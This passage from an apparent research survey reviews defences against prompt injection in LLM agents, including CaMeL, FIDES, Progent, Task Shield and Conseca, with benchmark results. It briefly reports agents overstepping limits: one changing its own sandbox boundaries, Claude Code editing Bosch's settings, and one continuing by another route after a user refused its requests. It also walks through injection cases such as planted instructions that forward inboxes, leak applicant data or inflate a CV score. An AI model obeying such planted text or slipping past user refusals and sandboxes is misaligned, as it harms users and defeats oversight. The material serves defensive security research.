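Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, considers both ideas useful rules of thumb but not complete defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, he said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. The magazine doesn't name the research, but such attacks are plausible because the trifecta is a poor description of sabotage or fraud, though it describes data theft well. For example, an agent that reads web pages and can delete files may have no private data to leak,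 but a planted instruction could still make it delete the files. A CV containing an instruction to raise its own score doesn't need to send any data out either.

Fogel also warned that limits that look firm can fail. Lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier because they contained every command the attacker needed. In other cases, an agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Claude Code did something similar when it edited Bosch's settings.

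### Six designs that keep outside text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a general principle. Once a model has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to set off any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current models, so they describe six ways to build narrower ones:

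| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Affect which listed action the model picks, if the text is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
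| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which the program then combines with the others | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Change values that the planning model passes on without seeing them |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before any outside text arrives | Change the values that the program handles |
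| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the steps taken before the deletion |

One of their case studies is a CV screener. In the simplest version, the model reads every CV in one context window, so an applicant can plant an instruction to reject everyone who worked for a particular company. In a map-reduce version, a separate model reads each CV and returns only a score, or fixed facts such as years of experience, and ordinary code ranks the applicants. A planted instruction can no longer change how other CVs are assessed, but it can still raise the applicant's own ranking.

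The patterns make systems somewhat less useful. An agent that must commit to its plan can't change course when it finds something unexpected, and a product recommender that reduces reviews to fixed categories will miss anything outside them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because outside emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. They are probably too optimistic, since people ask assistants to deal with whatever an email requests.

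### CaMeL on one email task

The best-known system of this type is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual-model idea from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In CaMeL, a privileged model plans, a quarantined model reads untrusted text, and an interpreter, which is a conventional program, runs the plan and makes every tool call.

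Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It fixes the plan by writing a three-step program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the latest email, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, and send the reminder to that address.

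The interpreter fetches the email and stores it in a variable. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter tags every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (the people who may see it). The quarantined model, which has no tools, then reads the email. The plan requires it to return an email address, which the interpreter stores in another variable and records as coming from the email. The privileged model never sees the email or the address.

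Before the last step, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool call with its tags and either permits or denies it. In Willison's example, the assistant may send email only to a trusted recipient. If the user's rules already mark Bob's address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

An attacker might plant text in the email. An instruction to forward the whole inbox would fail, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. But the text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the plan would continue with the wrong address. Willison's original design would then send the message, a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found. CaMeL's policy check stops the message because the address came from an untrusted email.

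A misdirected reminder does little harm, but the same trick could expose a private document. In the CaMeL paper's example, the user wants to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the trick would send it to a stranger. CaMeL's tags record who may read the document, so a policy can refuse to send it to anyone else. When CaMeL asks the user instead, the protection depends on the user remembering Bob's address.

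### How much CaMeL costs in use

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, running on OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent without a defence. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended system.

Later tests by other researchers found a larger drop in completed tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, with policies on and no attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the others, the model's plan would not have done what the user wanted, and a better planner would probably have done better. The policies blocked at least 17 legitimate tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL completed only 37.5 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks with policies on, about half its rate with them off.

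A user can approve a blocked action, so the task may still be completed. But each block counts as a failure in an unsupervised test. The lower completion rates from these tests are more relevant to a company that plans to run agents overnight.

CaMeL has most trouble when the task depends on what the agent finds. If a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the system can't write the plan before reading the list. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes another rival system, identified six such tasks in AgentDojo, and CaMeL completed none of them. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in which outside documents also contain useful instructions, and found severe drops in performance for CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan.

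CaMeL reduces task completion less for more capable models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They also found a gap in CaMeL's protection when agents work together. In their example, a user asks the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent reads the database, another sends messages, and a third coordinates them, all running CaMeL. An attacker has planted a request in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent never reads the planted text, but its plan pastes the summary into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging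 agent treats the entire request as its user's words, so it sends the details to both Julie and the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues pass instructions through one channel and outside data through another, much as a parameterised query does, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains outside data. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without either defence, so most of the improvement came from older models. The experiments ran without policies, so they tested only the protection that comes from fixing the plan in advance.

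### FIDES and labels on data

FIDES, a Microsoft system, relies on information-flow control, which labels data by origin or sensitivity and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a trust label and a list of permitted readers. When a program combines two pieces, x and y, the result takes the stricter label on both counts:

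readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

trusted(x, y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

If the recruiter and the hiring manager may read a CV, and the recruiter and a payroll clerk may read a salary table, then only the recruiter may read a text based on both. The text is also untrusted if either source is untrusted.

Two rules use the labels. A tool call with consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it. A call that sends information may go ahead only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

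Under these rules, once an ordinary agent reads one outside email, its whole context window counts as untrusted, and it can do nothing important until the session ends. FIDES therefore puts untrusted content in variables, as CaMeL does, and shows the planning model only the variables' names. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't fix the entire plan in advance. The planning model can query an isolated model about a variable and see the answer if it is short and has a fixed form.

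Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES stores the emails in a variable, and an isolated model answers yes or no to whether any of them requests a meeting. The planning model sees only that answer. If it is yes, the isolated model fills in a form with the date, time and participants, and FIDES sends the form to the calendar without showing it to the planning model. An attacker can still cause a bogus meeting by influencing the answer and the form, but a one-bit answer can't carry an instruction to forward the inbox.

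The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate run, after they had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
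| FIDES, rules off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack, with or without variables. The variables restored some of the usefulness lost to the rules, except on travel tasks, where the rules already permitted most of the necessary actions. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled the variables better and raised FIDES's score on travel to 68 per cent.

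The zeros are less impressive than they look because Costa and colleagues assigned the labels with perfect knowledge of where the attacks would be. They marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has to work out which of its own data is untrusted, and its mistakes are hard to see. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data that someone forgot to label as trusted.

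FIDES also controls only direct flows of data. If an agent orders from a supplier whenever stock falls below 100 units, the supplier can infer from the order that stock is low, even if the order contains no confidential figure. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing all such inference would bar an agent from almost any visible action after it had read private data. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated similar leaks in their own system, CaMeL.

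### Progent and rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call before it runs. A policy lists the permitted tools and the conditions on their inputs, such as allowing messages to only one person. The checker blocks all other calls, a form of default-deny. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more, so people don't have to write one for each task.

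Their example starts with a user who asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the policy must also permit reading messages and posting to Slack. One of the recent messages contains a planted request to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model that revises the policy might be misled by it too and propose permitting outgoing email.

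Progent therefore checks each revision with a solver, a conventional program for reasoning about logical conditions, which compares the old policy with the new one. The new policy takes effect automatically if it permits nothing extra; otherwise, someone must approve it. The solver can't tell Alice's legitimate request from the stranger's, since both would widen the policy, so both go to the approver. On AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of revisions needed approval.

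Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on the ASB benchmark. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies weaknesses that these figures don't capture. Progent doesn't cover attacks that only change the text the agent writes, and its guarantees depend on correct policies. Revising those policies based on hostile text may also loosen the restrictions, which matters most when a company sets the approver to approve automatically. *AgentDyn* found a sharp fall in the number of tasks Progent completed, because it is hard to work out the right permissions when an agent has many tools.

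### Attackers who know the rules

Adaptive attacks discredited many detectors, which raises the question of whether CaMeL, FIDES and Progent would withstand them. Their published success rates came mostly from fixed attacks, though the Progent paper includes some adaptive attacks, which succeeded about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of the time.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and so did the part of Progent that writes policies. The adaptive attack targeted that part by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the whole study three times:

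| | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording, which they chose to deceive the policy writer, also made the agent less likely to obey. They tested one handwritten template against one weak model, whereas Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers 800 tries per scenario. In the office setting, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so that third of the test gave no evidence about the defence. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

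*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) uses a stronger search, in which a program repeatedly rewrites the planted text and a language model explains why each attempt failed. The defence fixes a policy before the agent reads anything, so an attacker who knows the policy can only steer the agent among permitted actions. When a language model chose the policy, attackers still broke it in around 10 per cent of banking scenarios, but in none of the other three settings.

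These results suggest that an attacker can't change a fixed rule through persuasion, so whatever the rule forbids stays forbidden as long as the software enforcing it has no bugs. The attacker can still look for harmful actions that the rule permits, or influence whoever writes the rule. Neither study tested adaptive attacks on CaMeL or FIDES.

### Separating the roles

Under an old accounting rule called separation of duties, the person who proposes a payment shouldn't also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this rule to agents that run commands on a computer. The agent drafts an action, a policy gate permits or refuses it, a separate program carries out permitted actions, and an auditor reviews the record. Each approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run and works only once. The agent can't edit the gate, the policy or the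 record.

Jing assumes that the attacker already controls everything the agent writes, which is a harsh and useful test. The most important measurements used 117 dangerous commands in disguised form, alongside 54 legitimate tasks:

| Protection | Disguised commands that ran | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All the separate roles | 30.8% | 0% |
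| Separate roles and the operating system's sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, which restricts where the agent can write, accounts for the whole fall from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent and for all the refusals. The gate permitted work in a temporary folder that the sandbox kept closed, so a company might avoid some of the refusals by making the two agree. The 7.7 per cent comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran commands in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, a similar rate, but they were often not the ones the model had predicted. One of the 5 deleted a file outside the agent's workspace.

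For comparison, Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require approval before anything dangerous, and together they permitted 78.1 per cent of dangerous operations. But Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming the agent would approve its own request, so the figure is too high for a company where a person answers such requests. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence against relying on them. Even with the randomness setting at zero, they gave the same answer in all five runs of a case only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time.

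Jing also found four faults in the system itself, all by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design. In an early version, an agent could get one file approved, then swap in another and have it run instead.

### Who writes the rules

These systems all depend on someone knowing what to forbid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for enforcing rules outside the model, but acknowledges that making a policy capture what people intend is still an open problem. Rules can be too loose to stop attacks or too tight for the agent to do its work. Willison admires CaMeL but worries about any design that needs ordinary users to think about security policies. He says he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's permission system after two decades in application security.

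Asking the user only shifts the problem to them. People who approve one request after another start to approve them all, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback of CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that checking an email before it is sent is easy at a desk but hard through a voice assistant, and that even a careful user can miss data hidden in a reply. Progent's 6 per cent of revisions seems manageable on AgentDojo's short tasks, but an agent that works all day could generate many requests.

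The rules also need to account for who wrote each piece of text. Most systems trust everything in the user's request, so when a user pastes in a paragraph from a hostile web page, the attacker's text gets the user's authority.

### Harm through permitted actions

Some attacks do harm using only permitted actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that sends the user's schedule to the user's boss. Because the plan is fixed, text planted in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can rewrite the schedule. An attacker could use such a message to ask a colleague to approve something or ignore a warning. A false summary also does harm by misleading its reader, and CaMeL explicitly excludes such attacks from its protection.

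The CV scorer's central task has this weakness. In a CaMeL version, the quarantined model would read the CV and return a whole number from 0 to 100. A planted request for a 97 would produce a valid number, and the interpreter would correctly record that it came from the applicant's CV. A policy that rejected scores based on untrusted text would reject every score. FIDES accepts short answers in a fixed form because they are too small to carry instructions, and a number from 0 to 100 holds less than seven bits. But that limit doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker only wants a high score and doesn't need the number to carry an instruction.

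Beurer-Kellner and colleagues play down the risk that an instruction planted in a CV will raise the applicant's score, arguing that a particularly good-looking CV could also raise it. The comparison is only partly fair, because a recruiter can question a false claim about experience at an interview, while a planted instruction can raise the score without adding any claim to check.

The company can still decide what an untrusted score is allowed to trigger. If the score only sets the order in which the recruiter reads CVs, and no invitation goes out automatically, an undeserved 97 wastes a few minutes of the recruiter's time. It also moves every honest applicant ranked below it down one place, which matters if the recruiter stops after the first twenty.

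## Checking actions against what the user asked for

If a rule allows the CV scorer to email applicants, it can do so even when the recruiter only wanted scores. Some systems therefore check each step against the user's request while the agent works. This is Siu and colleagues' action-alignment condition, with a language model in place of the perfect oracle.

### Task Shield

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants the preparation steps for one dish on a menu. The menu's footer tells the agent to list instructions and costs for every dish. A detector would have little reason to flag this instruction, since it asks for nothing dangerous. Task Shield would reject it because the user never asked about the other dishes.

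The system processes every message in a conversation. A language model first lists the instructions that the message contains, including implied ones. Instructions from the user become the goals of the conversation, and Task Shield doesn't check them further. For each instruction e from any other source, including the agent's own plans and tool calls, the model gives a score c between 0 and 1 for how much e contributes to each goal. Ordinary code adds the scores:

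C(e) = c(e, goal 1) + c(e, goal 2) + … + c(e, goal n)

If the total is zero, Task Shield blocks the tool call and tells the agent which instruction failed and what the user's goals are. The agent can then try again. When the instruction comes from a document, the agent receives the document with a warning.

Suppose the recruiter asks for a CV to be scored. Opening the CV contributes to that goal, so it is allowed, while emailing phone numbers to an outsider should get a contribution score of zero. Jia and colleagues chose graded scores because a useful step doesn't always finish the job. For example, checking which rooms are free helps with booking a meeting room but doesn't complete the booking.

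They tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with a second instance of the same model as the shield:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.69% | 50.08% | 69.07% |
| Detector | 7.95% | 21.14% | 41.24% |
| Limiting the tools to those the task needs | 6.84% | 56.28% | 72.16% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.82% | 67.25% | 84.54% |
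| Task Shield | 2.07% | 69.79% | 73.20% |

This is a good result for 2024, and Task Shield didn't reduce the agent's usefulness. But the attacks were fixed texts, and Jia and colleagues ran each case only once. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks might get past the parts that depend on a language model, because the shield has to read the attacker's text to judge it.

The zero threshold is also lenient. An instruction that scores 0.1 passes, so an attacker only has to make a request look slightly useful. The attacker has more chances to do so when the user has several goals. A planted request to give a CV a score of 97 would probably pass easily, since it is clearly related to scoring the CV.

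### Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each user request before the agent reads anything from outside. The model's input is the request, the tools' documentation and some trusted context, which is information that the developer believes attackers can't alter, such as folder names and colleagues' addresses. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy.

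In one example, Alice asks an agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy allows the agent to send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting any email. The model adds a reason for each rule so that a person can review it. If the code refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and can propose something else.

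| | Task Shield | Conseca |
|---|---|---|
| What a model judges | Which passages are instructions, and how much each contributes to the user's goals | Which actions this request should allow |
| What fixed code does | Adds the scores and blocks a call that totals zero | Compares each call with the policy and blocks what it doesn't allow |
| What the judging model reads | The whole conversation, including outside text | The request, the tools' documentation and trusted context |

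Progent also uses a model to write policies, but revises them as the agent reads more. Conseca never gives outside text to the model that writes its policy, so a planted instruction can't loosen the policy. The drawback, as with CaMeL's plans, is that the model has to write the policy without information about what the agent will find.

In a test on 20 office tasks, each run five times, an agent without a policy completed 14.0 tasks on average and an agent with Conseca completed 12.0. An agent with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion completed 12.2, and one with a policy that forbade all changes completed none. Conseca sometimes blocked steps that a task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the simple agent then got stuck.

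Conseca's security test consisted of one planted email that asked for messages about urgent security flaws to be forwarded to another address at the company. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task but one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The result is promising, but a test with a single email can't give an attack success rate.

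Alice's policy restricts the sender, recipient and subject of a message but not its body, so a misled agent could still send her colleagues something false. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that Conseca assumes the policy writer is safe, and that a compromised agent could plan around the rules. The reasons Conseca returns with each refusal might help it do so. Conseca also checks each action separately, and Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that sending one email may be harmless while flooding an inbox isn't.

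### When the user leaves the details open

*AutoDojo*, the adaptive test by Ma and colleagues, covered ten defences but not Task Shield or Conseca. The attacker starts with known attacks and ranks them by how many different user requests they succeed on. A language model uses the ranking to infer the likely kind of defence and writes a new attack. Each attack has to work across several requests because a real attacker doesn't know what the user will ask for.

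DRIFT is the closest comparison to an intent check, as it includes a model that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against DRIFT rose from 2.6 per cent with AgentDojo's fixed attack to 6.4 per cent with the adaptive one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 3.9 to 9.0 per cent. DRIFT still resisted the attacks far better than PIGuard, but a modest attacker with no knowledge of the defence more than doubled the success rate.

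Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user had decided:

- In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as a new postal address to put on file.
- In a task with open details, the user names the action, and the agent has to read something to complete it. Paying the bill in a particular file is an example.
- In a task with an open action, the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, such as everything on a to-do list.

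When GPT-4o-mini had no defence, the fixed attack succeeded on 87.5 per cent of tasks with an open action, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for the other two kinds. Three filters seemed to narrow the gap, but once the attacks were adapted, they succeeded on 46 to 54 per cent of open-action tasks against all three.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of task. ROPE, which comes from some of the same researchers, accepts sensitive values only if they come from the user. For many requests with an open action, Progent and DRIFT keep the rate low by allowing the agent only to read, so the agent is safe but can't do the things on the list.

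Task Shield has to accept every item on such a list as contributing to the request, including any an attacker has added. The user would have to say who is allowed to add items.

### Planted goals close to the task

A precise request doesn't remove the problem if the attacker's goal is very similar to the user's. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this near-target prompt injection in *On Task, Off Track*. In their example, a user wants a public announcement of a workshop, based on planning notes that give a 10 a.m. start. An attacker who can add to the notes might try to make the assistant print an unrelated word, which most models now refuse to do. Or the attacker might try to get a normal announcement that gives the time as 11 a.m.

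Gong and colleagues built their benchmark, NTBench, from legitimate tasks, each with a correct answer. A language model proposed answers that kept most of the correct one but contained an error or something harmful, and wrote an instruction to produce each one. Gong and colleagues then filtered the proposals with automatic checks. Three experts reviewed 600 of the remaining proposals and confirmed that 87 to 98 per cent were wrong or harmful, depending on the type.

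The attacks placed the instructions in documents or tool results, with three attempts per case. All seven models faced the same attacks, which didn't adapt to any of them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. "Unrelated" refers to fixed goals from existing benchmarks.

| Model | Documents: unrelated | Documents: wrong answer | Documents: harmful answer | AgentDojo: unrelated | AgentDojo: wrong action | AgentDojo: harmful action |
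|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 27.6 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 | 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 8.3 |

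Every model did worse when the attacker's goal was close to the user's task. Meta-SecAlign, which was trained to resist injection, still followed instructions to give a wrong answer in more than a third of the document tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost immune when the attacker wants something unrelated to the task, but it gave the attacker's wrong answer in a third of cases.

The columns cover actions that differ in severity. Some of the wrong actions are minor, such as scheduling a payment for the following day, whereas an unrelated goal might be to change the user's password. The success tests also differ. For most near targets in AgentDojo, the agent only had to make the specified tool call, while an unrelated attack counted as successful only if it changed the simulated bank or inbox as the attacker wanted.

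NTBench's agents ran with no extra defence, so it doesn't test Task Shield or Conseca directly, but one of its banking tasks suggests how they would perform. A user asks for a recurring payment equal to what they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50, and the attacker wants the agent to schedule 51. Task Shield would probably give the call for 51 a high score, because scheduling that payment is the user's goal. Conseca couldn't put the right amount in its policy, because it writes the policy before the agent looks up past payments. If the user had typed the amount, Conseca could have limited the payment to 50.

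The CV scorer's undeserved 97 is a near target too, because the recruiter and the attacker both want a score.

### Harmful plans made of acceptable steps

The harm can also come from the user's own request. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues study systems in which a planning model splits a request into subtasks for other agents. An employee with ordinary access sends one normal-sounding request, and each subtask looks routine, but the whole plan breaks company policy. In one case, the agents extract customer account records, reformat them and publish them to an outside dashboard for the board, without the data-protection approval the company requires.

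Their HR cases work the same way with fields that an employee may see separately. For example, a recruiter may be allowed to see applicants' postcodes, ages and previous employers in separate reports, but a table combining all three could identify people who were supposed to be anonymous.

Ahad and colleagues had a language model write requests for 14 scenarios in finance, security and HR. In 10 of them (71 per cent), the resulting plan violated a policy even though the input filter passed the request and two safety classifiers passed every subtask. They also checked whether each subtask served the user's stated goal, much as Task Shield does. All the subtasks passed because the user wanted the result, so this kind of check can't catch a user who wants something the company forbids.

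Ahad and colleagues' results don't support their claim that every subtask passed six families of classifiers. One of the six flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks, and another flagged 11 of the 14 plans. These two were of little use because they also flagged many harmless subtasks and all eight harmless plans. Ahad and colleagues also argue that improving the checks on single subtasks could not close the gap. But when they asked a small language model to look for violations in single steps, it found one in each of the 14 scenarios. A judge that knows the company's policies might therefore catch some of these plans by checking one step at a time.

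One proposed defense checks the whole plan before any agent starts work. A language model reads the plan and must cite the policy clause behind any violation it reports. Four fixed rules also trace data through the plan to check for problems such as retrieving more records than necessary or sending them outside the company. Together, the model and the rules flagged all 10 harmful plans and none of the eight harmless ones.

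The perfect score follows partly from the study's design, because a plan counted as a successful attack only if the same model had judged it unsafe. The fixed rules give more independent evidence, catching nine of the 10 plans with no false alarms on the harmless ones. Checking the whole plan is sensible, but the study is small, and language models only simulated the agents' work. Ahad and colleagues suggest rejecting a plan automatically when the model's confidence is above 0.85 and sending doubtful cases to a person. Only four of the 10 plans were above that level, so a person would have had to decide on the other six.

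### Asking the user to confirm

Systems that can't tell what the user wants often ask, which helps only if the user reads the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit of approving everything "approval fatigue".

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see. That figure alone proves little, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands. In a test with dangerous commands, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, according to the website Hyrax, which summarised the company's data. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

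A classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session. Claude Code's auto mode uses this classifier instead of asking about each action, and it is now the default on several of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic is judging its own product here, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. However, an attacker can practise on a classifier, as Nasr and colleagues did with other detectors. Anthropic also warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous, the same difficulty that Ma and colleagues measured.

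Permission prompts also take time. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review. These customers may already have been more active, so fewer interruptions probably explain only part of the difference.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a set-up script, but not what the script will do.

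Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit.

In a preliminary study of 12 people described in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users were often unaware of lapses in their oversight. Watching an agent continuously is also hard. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operate a screen, with the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

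Asking users fewer, more informative questions would probably help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are shown, compared with 3 per cent of single prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. A plan also shows the combined effect of steps that look harmless separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a similar approval screen that links the action to earlier steps and shows their cumulative consequences.

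### Clarifying questions as a way in

If vague requests are risky, an agent could ask the user for the missing details before it acts. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the answer also contains hostile text. The researchers created 728 scenarios by removing one necessary detail, such as a date or a recipient, from each request in AgentDojo's tasks, so that the agent had to ask for it. In the ordinary version, the user's request was complete and the attack arrived in a tool's output. In the clarification version, the answer to the agent's question contained both the missing detail and the attacker's request.

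| Model | Attack in a tool's output | Attack in the answer to a question |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both versions, so not every model has this weakness. When the attack succeeded, the agent often completed the user's task as well, which would make the attack harder for the user to notice.

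Asking a question doesn't seem to do much harm by itself. When Sehwag and colleagues put the attack in a tool's output after the agent had asked its question, the success rate rose by 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points for the Gemini models, barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and fell for DeepSeek and Qwen models. When the attack is in the reply instead, most of the increase comes from the agent trusting an answer it requested. Some may also come from the wording of the hostile replies, because a model wrote each one to fit the agent's question, which a real attacker often wouldn't know.

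The attacker also needs a way to get text into the answer. A user who types a date from memory doesn't provide one. Sehwag and colleagues describe three more dangerous arrangements, in which the user copies the answer from a document the attacker has altered, the agent asks its question in a shared chat channel where other people can reply, or a program assembles the answer from sources an attacker can influence.

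Two light defences lowered the rate on the Gemini models. A filter that removes suspicious passages cut it from 35.7 to 27.0 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 24.3 to 12.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Restricting the agent's tools before its next action cut it to 23.9 and 19.3 per cent respectively. Neither defence can remove the problem, because the agent needs the answer and the tools for the task.

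Restricting the form of the answer may work better, though *ASPI* doesn't test it. About a quarter of the missing details were dates or times and a fifth were recipients, so an agent could often let the user pick from a calendar or contact list, which leaves no room for an instruction. If it's unclear which of two vacancies a CV is for, the CV scorer can show the recruiter both and accept only a choice between them. A recruiter who first checks an altered document may still choose the wrong vacancy.

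## Whether semantic security has become a discipline

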